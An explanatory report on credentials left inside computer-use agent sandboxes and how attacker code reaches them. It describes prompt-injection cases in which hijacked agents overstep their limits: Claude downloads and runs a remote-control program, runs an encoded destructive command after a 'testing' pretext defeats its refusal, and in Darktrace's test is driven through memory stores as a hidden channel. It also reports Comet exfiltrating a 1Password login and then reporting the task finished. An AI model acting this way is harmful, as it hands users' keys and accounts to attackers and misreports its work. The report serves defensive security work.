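# Secrets left inside computer-use agent sandboxes

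## Computer-use agents, their sandboxes and how attacker code comes to run in them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through the controls a person would use. It receives screenshots, moves the mouse, presses keys and often types commands at a command line. Companies use these agents for tasks that can only be done through a graphical interface, such as those in a supplier's web portal, an internal dashboard or an old desktop program. Models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so developers usually give the agent a separate computer, called a sandbox, that is isolated from the machine hosting it. But the agent needs accounts to do its job, so its sandbox often holds API keys, saved passwords and logged-in browser sessions, which a program running inside the sandbox can often read or use.

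### The loop between model and computer

The model never touches the computer directly. A program known as the harness stands between the two and repeats a short cycle, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of the actions it may request.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at a given pixel.
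3. The harness carries out the actions, takes a fresh screenshot and sends it back.
4. The model requests the next actions, and so on until it replies with plain text or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

Claude currently has 17 such actions and can request several at once, such as clicking a search field, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. Anthropic's starter example adds a tool that runs commands in Bash, the usual Linux command line. Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for the Gemini models. OpenAI also supports it, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script and the developer's program runs it on the desktop. An agent with a command line or a script tool can start any program that its user account may start. An agent with only a mouse can often do the same by opening a terminal window or double-clicking a file.

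The harness relays clicks and, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, also handles approvals, records the run and recovers from failures. With each call to the model, it ordinarily sends a model API key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. A valuable key therefore tends to be present wherever the harness runs.

### Containers, virtual machines and the host

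The host is the computer on which the sandbox runs. The sandbox itself is usually either a container or a virtual machine.

A container is a group of programs to which the host's operating system gives their own view of files, processes and network. Docker is the best-known software for running containers. The programs in a container still share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of coding agents, identifies the shared kernel as a limit of this kind of confinement.

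A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs a complete operating system on it. The one Anthropic built for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, has its own Linux kernel, files and list of running processes, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*. A program inside would have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host computer. A microVM is a small virtual machine that leaves out most of the simulated hardware so that it starts quickly. Docker now uses microVMs for its agent sandboxes, and BoxLite, another sandbox tool, puts the agent's entire desktop in one and destroys it when the job ends.

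Developers choose among these sandboxes mainly by how hard each is to break out of and how much it costs to run. All of them are meant to isolate the agent from the host and limit the damage it can do, which is why Google advises developers to run the agent in a virtual machine or container. If the agent deletes the wrong folder or installs something harmful, the developer discards the sandbox and starts another.

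### Where the harness runs

Developers connect the harness to the sandbox in two ways, which Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, named "agent in sandbox" and "sandbox as tool". In the first, the harness runs inside the sandbox, next to the browser and command line it controls. In the second, it runs on the developer's machine or server and sends instructions to the sandbox over a network.

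Computer use began with the harness running inside the sandbox. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, reproduced the single Docker command that let anyone try Anthropic's demo on the day of its release. The command started a container with a Linux desktop, a browser and the harness, and passed in the user's API key as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Anthropic's reference version still runs everything in one container. Modal, a cloud provider, publishes instructions for running the same demo on its servers. The instructions put the key in the sandbox's environment and then pass it explicitly to the ordinary user account that runs the demo. *Computer Use*, Agent Sandbox's guide to running agents on Kubernetes (a system that manages containers across many machines), includes a Gemini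 template in which the user instead sends the key with each task to a server inside the sandbox.

In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), for example, the harness runs outside the sandbox. The loop runs in a notebook, a document of executable Python code, under the developer's control. It sends clicks and keystrokes to a Linux desktop that the developer rents from Daytona, a sandbox provider, and the agent fills in a conference registration form there. The OpenAI and Daytona keys stay in the notebook's environment, and the code never writes either to the sandbox. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* likewise separates a trusted runtime, where the agent's logic runs, from the sandbox, where risky code runs.

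With the harness inside the sandbox, Chase notes, the agent works just as it did on the developer's laptop, with direct access to its files. But its API keys, code and prompts must then be in the sandbox too, where an intruder could copy them. Nuno Campos, an engineer whom Chase quotes, adds that no part of such an agent can have more privileges than its command line. A developer who wants the agent to search the web, for instance, has to let any code it runs do so as well. With the harness outside, the main drawback is delay, since every action crosses a network. OpenAI accepts the inside layout as a convenience for prototypes but warns that it puts the harness and the code the model runs within the same boundary.

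Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the harness, sandbox and session log in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code that Claude wrote also ran beside the service's credentials, so an attacker "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". For both reasons, Anthropic moved the harness out of the container. The change also cut the median wait for the first piece of output by about 60%, because the model could start without waiting for a container.

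Moving the harness out of the sandbox takes the model key out too, but the browser stays inside with any accounts the agent has logged in to, as does any SSH key the agent uses from the command line. Running the harness inside does not always bring every credential in with it. The first version of Cowork ran its loop within the virtual machine, yet Anthropic kept the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets. The harness's location usually determines where the model key sits, but each of the other secrets has to be considered separately.

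### Prompt injection and attacker code

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, a PDF, an error message or text in an image, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. A computer-use agent takes in whatever appears on its screen, so outsiders have many places to plant instructions. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, assumes an attacker who can leave material where the agent will come across it but cannot break into the agent's platform or alter the model. The agent in this scenario works in a session with its login cookies already in place. The study lists running arbitrary code and stealing environment variables and tokens among the attacker's possible goals.

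Attacker code is a program or command that an attacker has chosen and a hijacked agent runs in its sandbox. Jones and colleagues point out that an agent can end up running an untrusted program through a series of ordinary steps, such as downloading a file and saving it to disk, even though each step looks harmless.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed this in October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released computer use. *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the whole attack. He first set up a control server, the kind intruders use to command machines they have broken into, and built a small Linux program that connects to it when run. He then put the program on a web server and wrote a page for Claude to visit.

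Rehberger first tried to get Claude to download the program from the command line by putting instructions on web pages. Claude ran a command as instructed but would not download from an untrusted address. Rehberger then tried a tactic that scammers use on people. His new page had one sentence, addressed to the computer, which linked to a "Support Tool" and asked the reader to download and launch it. Claude clicked the link. When it could not at first find the file in the download folder, it searched for it, made it executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server and gave him a command line on the machine Claude was using.

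Rehberger did not go on to look for secrets. One would have been easy to find in a container started with the command that Willison reproduced, because the user's API key was in the container's environment.

The demonstration used an early model, but the method still worked in 2025. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes how Rehberger tested it that year on OpenHands, a popular open-source coding agent, using the same page with only the program changed. The user asked only to load a website, and the agent downloaded the program and ran it. Rehberger reported the problem to the developers in March and published it in August, after more than 140 days. He recommended running OpenHands in a sandbox, but added that any code, data or secrets inside would remain exposed.

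Model developers have since made injection harder. Anthropic trains Claude to resist it and scans screenshots and other tool results for planted instructions, but still warns that Claude will sometimes obey commands it finds in content. On one benchmark, Anthropic puts the success rate against one recent model at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An agent that reads strangers' documents all day gives an attacker many attempts, so it seems wise to plan for an occasional success.

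### What the wall protects

A secret is any data that grants access to a service, such as a key, a token, a password, or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in to a website. Many secrets, including most API keys, are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine. The provider checks that an API key is valid but cannot tell from the key alone whether its customer or a thief sent it.

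A sandbox protects the host from code running inside it, but does not protect the sandbox's other contents from that code. If the agent's browser, command line and keys are all in one virtual machine, attacker code that the agent runs there can misuse the keys without escaping the sandbox, so even perfect isolation from the host would not prevent it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers that code the agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* makes the same point about containers, where a hijacked agent keeps its access to everything the developer has mounted, or made available, inside.

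Some computer-use features run without a sandbox. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, but it can also operate the user's own desktop. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" in that case. Instead, Claude asks permission before it uses each application, users can block applications, and a scanner looks for signs of prompt injection. A hijacked agent on that desktop is already among the user's own programs and logins, and there is no sandbox to mistake for protection. That mistake happens when someone puts real credentials in a sandbox because it seems safe.

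Consider a company that has handed its invoices to an agent. The agent works in a virtual machine, with the harness inside. Each morning it opens the company's webmail, downloads the new invoices, checks them against orders on a supplier's portal and files the results. The virtual machine holds everything it needs for this:

| Secret | Where it sits | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Environment variable | Calling the model |
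| Two logged-in sessions | Browser | Reading webmail and using the supplier portal |
| Two saved passwords | Browser's password store | Logging in again when a session expires |
| SSH key, which opens a remote computer's command line | File in the agent's home folder | Copying finished records to the accounting server |
| Cloud access key | Configuration file | Archiving the invoices in cloud storage |

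Anyone who knows the company's billing address can send this agent a document. Suppose an invoice arrives as a PDF that does not display properly, with instructions to install a viewer from a link. If the model complies, as Claude did in 2024, the company's host machine stays safe, but the fake viewer runs under the same user account as the browser and the harness.

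## Model API keys and other secrets in environment variables

The fake viewer can get the model API key more easily than any other secret in the invoice agent's virtual machine, because the key is in an environment variable. The operating system gives each program a list of these named values, mostly ordinary settings such as the location of the user's home folder and the language for messages. Any program can read its own list without a password.

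Developers have good reasons for putting secrets in environment variables. A key written into source code is copied wherever the code is, sometimes to a public repository, and a key built into a container image goes to everyone who downloads the image. OpenAI tells developers to avoid both. With an environment variable, a developer can run the same image with a test key or a customer's key. Setup is simple because the model providers' software libraries look for the key under a standard name. Developers often pass database passwords, GitHub tokens and cloud keys to programs the same way. The practice developed on servers that ran only code their owners had chosen, but an agent's sandbox may run code the agent has just written or downloaded.

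### How a key spreads through the sandbox

When a program starts another program, called a child process, the child receives a copy of its parent's environment variables unless the parent supplies a different list. If the harness has the model key and opens a Bash command line for the agent, Bash inherits the key. If the agent then uses Bash to start an installer, the installer and anything it starts also inherit the key, although only the harness needed it. In a container, this inheritance begins even earlier, because Docker gives the variables in its start command to the container's first process, from which the other processes descend.

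A harness can keep the model key from the commands it runs by leaving it out of the environment variables it passes to them. Anthropic built this protection into its Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent in response to activity on GitHub. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that Bash commands could start with secrets removed from their environment, but the agent's file-reading tool did not run under the same restrictions. Linux exposes each process's environment as a file, so the tool could open that file and return the model key. An outsider could try to trigger this by planting instructions in a bug report or comment that the agent would read.

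The same Linux feature exposes the key to programs that did not inherit it, because a process can normally read the environment of any other process under the same user account. If Claude launches the fake viewer by double-clicking it on the desktop, the viewer may have no key in its own environment, but it can read the key in the harness's environment. The harness can delete the variable after reading it, but the original copy usually stays in the harness's memory, where other processes can still read it. A process can also have the kernel block such reads from ordinary accounts, and some programs that hold passwords or keys do this.

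Keys leak into files as well. Error-reporting software may attach the environment to a crash report to help developers reproduce the fault, and a debugging line that prints all of a program's settings will put the key in a log. Those copies can outlast the sandbox and may reach people who were never supposed to have the key. Claude Code also saves a command, including any secret in it, when a user approves the command and chooses not to be asked again. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

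The key can also reach the model itself. Normally the model doesn't see the key, because the harness attaches it to each request separately from the text the model reads. But the model does read whatever its commands print. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the program running the agent adds every tool result to a growing list of messages and gives the model that list at each step. An agent might print all its environment variables to find out why an installation failed. The key would then be in the model's context for the rest of the task, and probably in the saved transcript too. A web page with planted instructions could then get the model to type the key into a form, without the attacker running any code.

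### What a separate user account changes

A developer can run the harness under one user account and the agent's command line and browser under another. On Linux, an ordinary account cannot read the environment of another account's processes, so attacker code that the agent runs could not read the key from the harness's environment.

The separation is easy to undo by accident. The harness has to start the agent's programs with a clean set of environment variables, or they inherit the key. Any tool that the harness runs under its own account, such as a file reader, must not read the harness's environment, or it recreates the gap that Microsoft found. The agent's account must not be able to act as root, the Linux administrator account, which can read everything.

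An experiment by the security company HiddenLayer suggests that that last condition did not hold in the container Anthropic released with computer use in 2024. Martin (2024), in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, asked Claude to open a PDF in the home folder and follow its setup instructions, which included a command to delete every file on the system with administrator rights. Claude recognized the danger and stopped. Martin then disguised the command with two simple encodings and added a note saying that this was a virtual environment for security testing, where dangerous commands were acceptable. Claude decoded and ran the command, which wiped the filesystem. That required administrator rights, and attacker code with the same rights could have read the harness's environment whichever account the harness used.

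Even a well-maintained separate account protects only the secrets the harness holds. The browser and the SSH program have to run under the agent's account because the agent uses them, so attacker code can still reach their secrets.

Pirch and colleagues tested how well similar barriers work in practice. They compared the very popular OpenClaw with three alternatives, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four are open-source personal agents that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. Each agent ran in a fresh virtual machine while a monitor in the kernel recorded what it did. The researchers tried 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. In one attack, someone chatting with the agent tried to retrieve secrets from its environment variables. This worked on OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, and failed on the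 other three.

Those three agents used different barriers. IronClaw runs many of its tools in their own small sandboxes, which can access little beyond the agent's working folder. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container but keeps credentials where the agent cannot directly reach them. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers had switched it on. IronClaw and NemoClaw protect the key by putting a barrier between it and the code the agent runs. A container around the whole agent does not provide that barrier by itself. Pirch and colleagues tried only direct attacks, so an indirect one might still succeed. All four agents also failed other tests. For instance, each could be made to send messages to people it should not have contacted.

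### Hiding a key from the program that uses it

If the harness is inside the sandbox, the model API key has to be available there for as long as the agent works, because every call to the model needs it. A task with 50 rounds of clicks and screenshots takes about 50 calls. Many other secrets are needed only occasionally. The invoice agent, for example, uses its SSH key once a day to copy finished records to the accounting server, and the company could in principle supply the key for that minute and then remove it. Almost every agent that uses a commercial model needs a model key, whatever else it can access, so this key is the typical secret in an environment variable.

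A coding agent needs a key to reach its model, but it may leak that key. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) encountered this problem at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf, a German research center, while building Terok, an open-source environment for coding agents. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, they call the case particularly puzzling, because the developer has to keep the key secret from the program that needs it. They first assumed that a container would be enough protection, but concluded that the key must not be anywhere the agent can reach, which rules out the whole container or virtual machine. As evidence of the danger, they cite a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for calling models, that tried to steal model keys in March 2026.

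Anthropic's 2024 container held the user's API key in an environment variable and ran Claude's commands in the same container as the harness. This was convenient for someone trying out a beta feature with their own key, and Anthropic warned users to take precautions. A company that used the same setup for daily work would give every program the agent ran access to the API key it is billed for.

Protecting the variable from other programs would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to make the harness send the key to the wrong address. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, found that a project's configuration files could change Claude Code's settings, including environment variables, when a user downloaded and opened the project. According to Check Point, a malicious project could use this to redirect Claude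 Code's requests, which normally include the key, before the user had agreed to anything. Check Point worked with Anthropic's security team on the flaws.

### Moving the harness out, or weakening the key

Moving the harness out of the sandbox also removes the model API key, provided the harness does not copy its own environment into the sandbox when creating it. Attacker code in the sandbox then finds no model key to use elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still waste money on model calls made through the harness until someone or something stops it.

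OpenAI has a different arrangement for agents whose sandboxes connect to its own service. A program called an executor runs inside the sandbox and makes the connection. It has to identify itself somehow, so it needs a key of its own. OpenAI therefore has developers use two:

| Key | Where it belongs | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Application key | Outside the sandbox | Managing agent sessions and paying for calls to the model |
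| Environment key | Inside the sandbox, in an environment variable | Connecting an environment |

The environment key cannot authorize any other action. OpenAI does not try to hide the key from code written by the agent, and warns that such code can read it. A thief could not use the key to call a model but might try to connect their own machine with it, so a developer should revoke it after a break-in.

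This works only because the sandbox no longer makes the calls to the model. A harness that makes those calls itself needs a key with permission to make them, and a developer cannot remove that permission without stopping the agent. OpenAI's environment key therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to keep an ordinary harness in the sandbox. That developer can instead give the harness a placeholder that is useless on its own, and have a credential broker outside the sandbox replace it with the real key. Terok does roughly this.

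Storing a key more securely does little by itself to keep it from the agent. Many companies keep long-lived keys in a secrets manager, a service that stores them encrypted and provides them on request. OpenAI recommends using one, but warns that the agent's code can read a secret once the manager has delivered it to the sandbox.

### What thieves do with a stolen model key

The simplest use of a stolen key is to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a study that Google and its incident-response company Mandiant published in November, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated at banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these break-ins passed $100,000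 in a single day. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims lost $1 million in total before they cut off the access.

A leaked key can also cost a small customer a lot of money. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a team that normally spent $180 a month on Google's models. After someone got hold of its API key, the bill reached about $82,000 in 48 hours. The team did not know how the key had leaked.

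Such cases become known because a victim called in investigators or complained in public, so they show how severe a theft can be, and a typical one probably costs less. Google's cases also include stolen cloud accounts, which can give access to more than models. Still, the sums are large enough to explain why thieves look for these keys, and a bearer credential stolen from an agent's sandbox is as useful to them as one stolen from anywhere else.

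Organizations with AI expertise also have keys stolen. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its model API keys in March 2026. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, stresses that nobody noticed for weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money. This may also have made the theft harder to notice, since no large invoice would have arrived. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss and increased its security spending.

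A thief who doesn't need the model access can sell it. Google found underground markets for model credentials, and David describes one service, Jet Night, that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. A buyer of such a plan could use far more than $60 of someone else's credit each month.

A stolen model API key may give access to files as well as the model. Anthropic's customers divide their accounts into workspaces, where several people and programs can share files. Check Point warned that a thief with one key could read, change or delete what others had stored in the same workspace. The damage depends on what is stored there. If an invoice agent has its own workspace, its key might expose very little, but if it uses the key of the company's main AI project, that project's files could be exposed too. OpenAI's advice to create a dedicated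 project for each application helps limit this exposure.

### Using the provider as a hidden channel

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace's *Living off the AI* demonstrated a less obvious use, in which an intruder controls a hijacked machine through a model provider's own service. Intruders usually need a server to send orders and collect stolen files, and defenders look for traffic to such servers. Darktrace's researchers instead used memory stores, which are collections of text files where Anthropic's hosted agents keep notes between sessions.

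Zorz (2026), in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, describes a test on a simulated corporate network where the intruder already had a foothold on a Linux machine. A small program found Claude Code, collected the user's Claude credentials and set up a background service that kept starting Claude Code with its confirmation prompts turned off. The researchers created a memory store with three text files. Each new run of Claude Code recorded in the first file that it was active, read a job from the second, did the job and wrote the result in the third. The jobs were in plain English, so the operator could state an aim and leave the model to work out the commands.

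Claude Code mapped the network and found employees' names and a password on an open file server. It generated 190 possible usernames and tried the password on them until it found the matching account. With that account it downloaded a 1 GB file, split it into three pieces and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage. These steps took nine jobs. Once the agent was set up, all its orders and results passed through the address that Claude Code normally contacts to call the model.

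Darktrace has tested the method only on Anthropic's platform and has not seen criminals use it. The method does not rely on a flaw in the platform. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Zorz that OpenAI has an equivalent of the file upload but the memory stores are specific to Claude. An ordinary Anthropic API key can reach those stores even if its owner has never used the hosted agents, but Claude Code's credentials can't if they come through OAuth, a system for granting a program limited access to an account. Bazalgette said exposure depends partly on such limits on credentials and partly on whether customers can see what someone writes to the store.

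The victim in the test was an ordinary machine on an office network. Most of the nine jobs would fail in a well-isolated sandbox, which would have no file servers or colleagues' accounts to attack, but the channel itself would probably still work. Terok, like many sandboxes, has a firewall that refuses connections to unapproved destinations, which is meant to keep a stolen key from getting out. But a harness inside the sandbox has to reach its model, so the outbound allowlist (the list of destinations the sandbox may contact) must allow some route to the provider. If that route also carries requests to the provider's storage, an intruder can use it to send orders in and files out.

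### The invoice agent's key

The fake viewer runs under the same user account as the harness, so it can read the model key without administrator rights or a flaw in Linux. If the network allows it, the program can send the key to the viewer's maker within seconds. It might then display the invoice properly, and the agent would carry on with its work because copying a key does not disable it.

The company might first learn of the theft from its bill. Deleting the virtual machine would remove the viewer, but the thief could keep using the copied key until someone revoked it at the provider. Starting a new machine with the same key would not stop this.

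Running the harness under its own account would help, provided that the agent could not become administrator and the harness passed on only variables that contain no secrets. Moving the harness to one of the company's own servers would help more, because the key would no longer be in the virtual machine. The fake viewer would then have to look for secrets in the browser, which must stay in the virtual machine because the agent needs it to read the company's webmail.

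## Logged-in browser sessions and saved passwords

The invoice agent's browser holds logged-in sessions for the company's webmail and the supplier's portal, and a saved password for each. All four secrets stay in the virtual machine even if the harness runs outside it.

### What a session cookie is worth to a thief

The web's basic protocol treats each request separately, so a website needs a way to recognize someone who has already logged in. When someone logs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, usually a long random string, and the browser attaches it to every later request to that site. The site looks up the string and treats the request as coming from the account's owner.

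A session cookie is normally a bearer credential, like an API key. The site checks the password only at login, normally together with the second factor, such as a code from a phone, so someone who copies the cookie afterwards skips both checks. Notebookcheck makes this point about the sessions that ChatGPT's browser keeps. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), a Google announcement, adds that cookies often stay valid for a long time and that thieves bundle and sell the access.

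Some websites check for a session that suddenly continues from another country, or require the password again before a sensitive change. The location check doesn't detect a thief working from inside the sandbox, because those requests come from the usual address.

Deleting a session cookie logs out the browser that held it, but any copy of the cookie keeps working until it expires or the website cancels the session. After a theft, the account owner has to find the site's option for signing out everywhere.

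A thief can use a saved password to start new sessions from any machine until someone changes the password, even after the owner signs out everywhere. Many sites also ask for the current password before they let anyone change it, so a thief who has it may be able to lock the owner out. People reuse passwords, so a thief will try a stolen one on other sites, whereas a cookie works only on the site that issued it. However, a second factor will often stop a thief who has only the password, but it won't stop one who has copied a cookie.

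A single cookie can expose more at companies that use single sign-on, because a session with the central login service can open the email, the accounting software and any other service that uses the same login.

### How browsers protect what they store

Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet are built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser. Chromium keeps a user's cookies, saved passwords and history in a folder called a profile. It encrypts the cookies and passwords, and relies on the operating system to keep the encryption key.

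On Windows, Chromium long relied on a system service that decrypts data for any program running under the user's account. This protects the data if the disk is stolen, but not if the user runs malware. In July 2024 Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome, starting with cookies. A Windows service with system privileges now checks which program made the request and releases the key only to Chrome. Malware has to gain those privileges or inject code into Chrome, and security software is more likely to detect either. Makers of password-stealing malware found ways around the new protection within months. Ackerman and colleagues concede that no operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft with software alone, since malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies.

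On a Mac, the key is in the system's keychain, which identifies programs by their digital signatures. If a program other than the browser requests the key, macOS prompts the user for permission and the account password.

Most agent sandboxes run Linux, where Chromium normally gets the key that encrypts cookies and saved passwords from a keyring. A keyring is a program that stores secrets and unlocks them when the user logs in with a password. Once it is unlocked, any program in the same user's session can generally read them. When software creates a sandbox on demand, nobody is there to type a password, and often there is no keyring at all. Chromium then falls back on a fixed key that is the same in every copy and public in the source code, so any program that can read the encrypted files can decrypt them. Playwright and Puppeteer, libraries for controlling browsers, have long used this fallback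 by default so that the browser doesn't stall on a password prompt.

The sample desktop that Anthropic provides for computer use comes with Firefox, which stores cookies on disk unencrypted. Firefox encrypts saved passwords but keeps the key in the same profile, where it is unprotected unless the user sets a separate password.

In a typical Linux sandbox, the browser's profile folder is effectively a set of working logins, and so is any backup of it. If a developer logs the agent in once and saves an image of the sandbox to start others from, anyone who obtains the image may also obtain the logins.

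### The interface that drives the browser

A harness can control a browser through screenshots and mouse clicks or through the browser's automation interface. Chromium's version, the DevTools Protocol, began as a tool for developers to inspect and debug web pages. It suits agents because a program can select a button by name instead of estimating its position on the screen. For tasks that stay within web pages, Anthropic recommends a separate browser tool over its screenshot-based one. The browser tool reads and acts on the page itself.

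A program connected to the browser through the DevTools Protocol has almost complete control of it. The program can open and read pages, fill in forms and retrieve session cookies, including those that websites hide from scripts on their own pages. Encrypting the cookies on disk doesn't prevent this, because the browser has already decrypted them to use them.

The interface is often a network port on the same machine, with no password. The developer opens it for the harness, but attacker code in the sandbox can also connect to it. Chromium can instead use a private channel to the program that launched it, which other programs cannot simply join. That works when the launching program is in the sandbox. A harness on another machine needs a network connection, and the developer then has to make sure nobody else can reach it.

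Google restricted Chrome's remote debugging interface in 2025, after thieves began using it to get around App-Bound Encryption. Chrome no longer opens the interface for the user's normal profile, so a developer who wants automation has to give Chrome a separate data folder. This protects a person's everyday browser but does little for an agent, whose browser usually runs from a separate folder that contains the agent's logins.

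### Why the agent stays logged in

The simplest way to log an agent in is to put the username and password in the prompt. The password is then in the model's context, where it is as exposed to a malicious page as an API key that the agent has printed. Anthropic's documentation describes this method but warns that work in logged-in applications raises the risk of harm from prompt injection.

Consumer products have tried to keep passwords away from the model. In ChatGPT agent, a feature that OpenAI has since retired, the agent paused at a login page so the user could take control of its remote browser and type the password. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control. When the user handed the browser back, the agent continued in the logged-in account, and the cookies stayed for later sessions.

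OpenAI was more cautious at first with the replacement, a browser that runs on its own servers. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, from July 2026, the browser could only use public pages, and tasks stopped at any login. The browser now accepts logins through a special form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address. The username and password then go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model cannot see them and ChatGPT does not store them.

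OpenAI keeps the logged-in session for future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. This is convenient, and for some agents it is close to necessary, because an assistant that manages someone's bills overnight can hardly ask them for a phone code while they sleep. OpenAI's dots, assistants that keep working between chats, can now log in with a user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the user approves the login once, not on every visit.

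A login form that hides the password from the model is useful because a password can be reused and gives broader access than a session. But a hijacked agent that is already logged in can misuse the account without the password. OpenAI leaves the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the user, and Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm.

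### Where current products keep logins

An agent working in the user's everyday browser can reach every account logged in there, while an agent with its own browser starts with no logins and gets only those the user adds. Some companies offer both options. ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser with separate data, and OpenAI's Chrome extension can use the user's existing sessions. Claude's desktop app also has a built-in browser, and Claude can work in the user's own Chrome if the user prefers.

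Google built its consumer agent into Chrome. When it launched in January 2026, the agent worked in the user's logged-in browser and could sign in with Google's password manager if the user gave permission. Companies that rent out browsers for agents tend to start with an empty profile instead. Browserbase, for instance, does this for each session unless the developer chooses to save a profile and load it again.

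| Product | Browser the agent uses | Logins available to it | How to keep it out of an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser, dots | Separate browser on OpenAI's servers | Those the user has added, until they expire | Don't sign in, block the site or clear its data |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Built-in browser or the user's Chrome | The built-in browser's own, or those in Chrome | Use the built-in browser without signing in |
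| Claude desktop app | Built-in browser or the user's Chrome | In Chrome, the user's existing ones | Use the built-in browser without signing in |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user's Chrome | The user's existing ones | Use a Chrome profile without that login |
| Comet | The user's own browser | The user's existing ones | Block the agent on that site |
| Browserbase | Separate browser on its servers | None, unless the developer loads a saved profile | Start with an empty profile |
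| Claude or Gemini through a developer's own harness | Whatever the developer installs | Whatever the developer sets up | Start with an empty profile |

An explicit logged-out mode is rarer. OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, had one. According to OpenAI, the agent ignored the user's existing cookies in this mode, so someone could have it research a purchase without giving it access to their email account. OpenAI withdrew Atlas after ten months (Hale, July 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). A user can get much the same effect by keeping a separate browser for the agent and never signing in to anything with it.

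When a task needs an account, it matters which other accounts the agent can reach through the same browser. An agent that compares prices on public pages does not need the user's email, but in an everyday browser it usually has access to it.

### When the password manager is unlocked

A password manager such as 1Password keeps logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in when the user visits a website. This is safer on disk than the browser's own storage, but how well it protects against a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can do while the vault is open.

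An ordinary password manager is designed for a person at the keyboard. 1Password never fills in a login without some input from the user, partly so that a fake page cannot collect passwords silently. An agent that controls the browser can supply that input itself, so it can log in to any site whose login is saved in the vault. If it can open the vault's own pages, it can also read the passwords there. It cannot make 1Password fill in a login on the wrong site, because the software compares the page's address with the one saved in the vault.

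Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* showed how much damage that could do. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, tested Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity, with 1Password's extension installed. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so the experiment used no sandbox. But the weakness did not depend on the host, so an agent in a virtual machine with the same extension unlocked would have been just as exposed.

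The attack began with a calendar invitation that looked like a normal meeting at the top. The researchers put their instructions further down, where a person was unlikely to scroll. To make the instructions look less like commands to steal something, they wrote them in a mixture of Hebrew and English, as a story about a woman guiding her assistant. They also imitated the way Comet represents buttons internally and the format of reminders in its system prompt. In one fake reminder, they told Comet that the invitation's "Yes" button was broken and that it should use the attacker's button instead.

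The user only had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting. Comet followed the link and went to 1Password's website, where the unlocked extension signed it in automatically. Comet searched for an entry, revealed the password and opened a web address that belonged to the researchers and contained the username and password. The browser handled this as an ordinary page visit. Comet then returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished. It did all this in a side panel, in the background.

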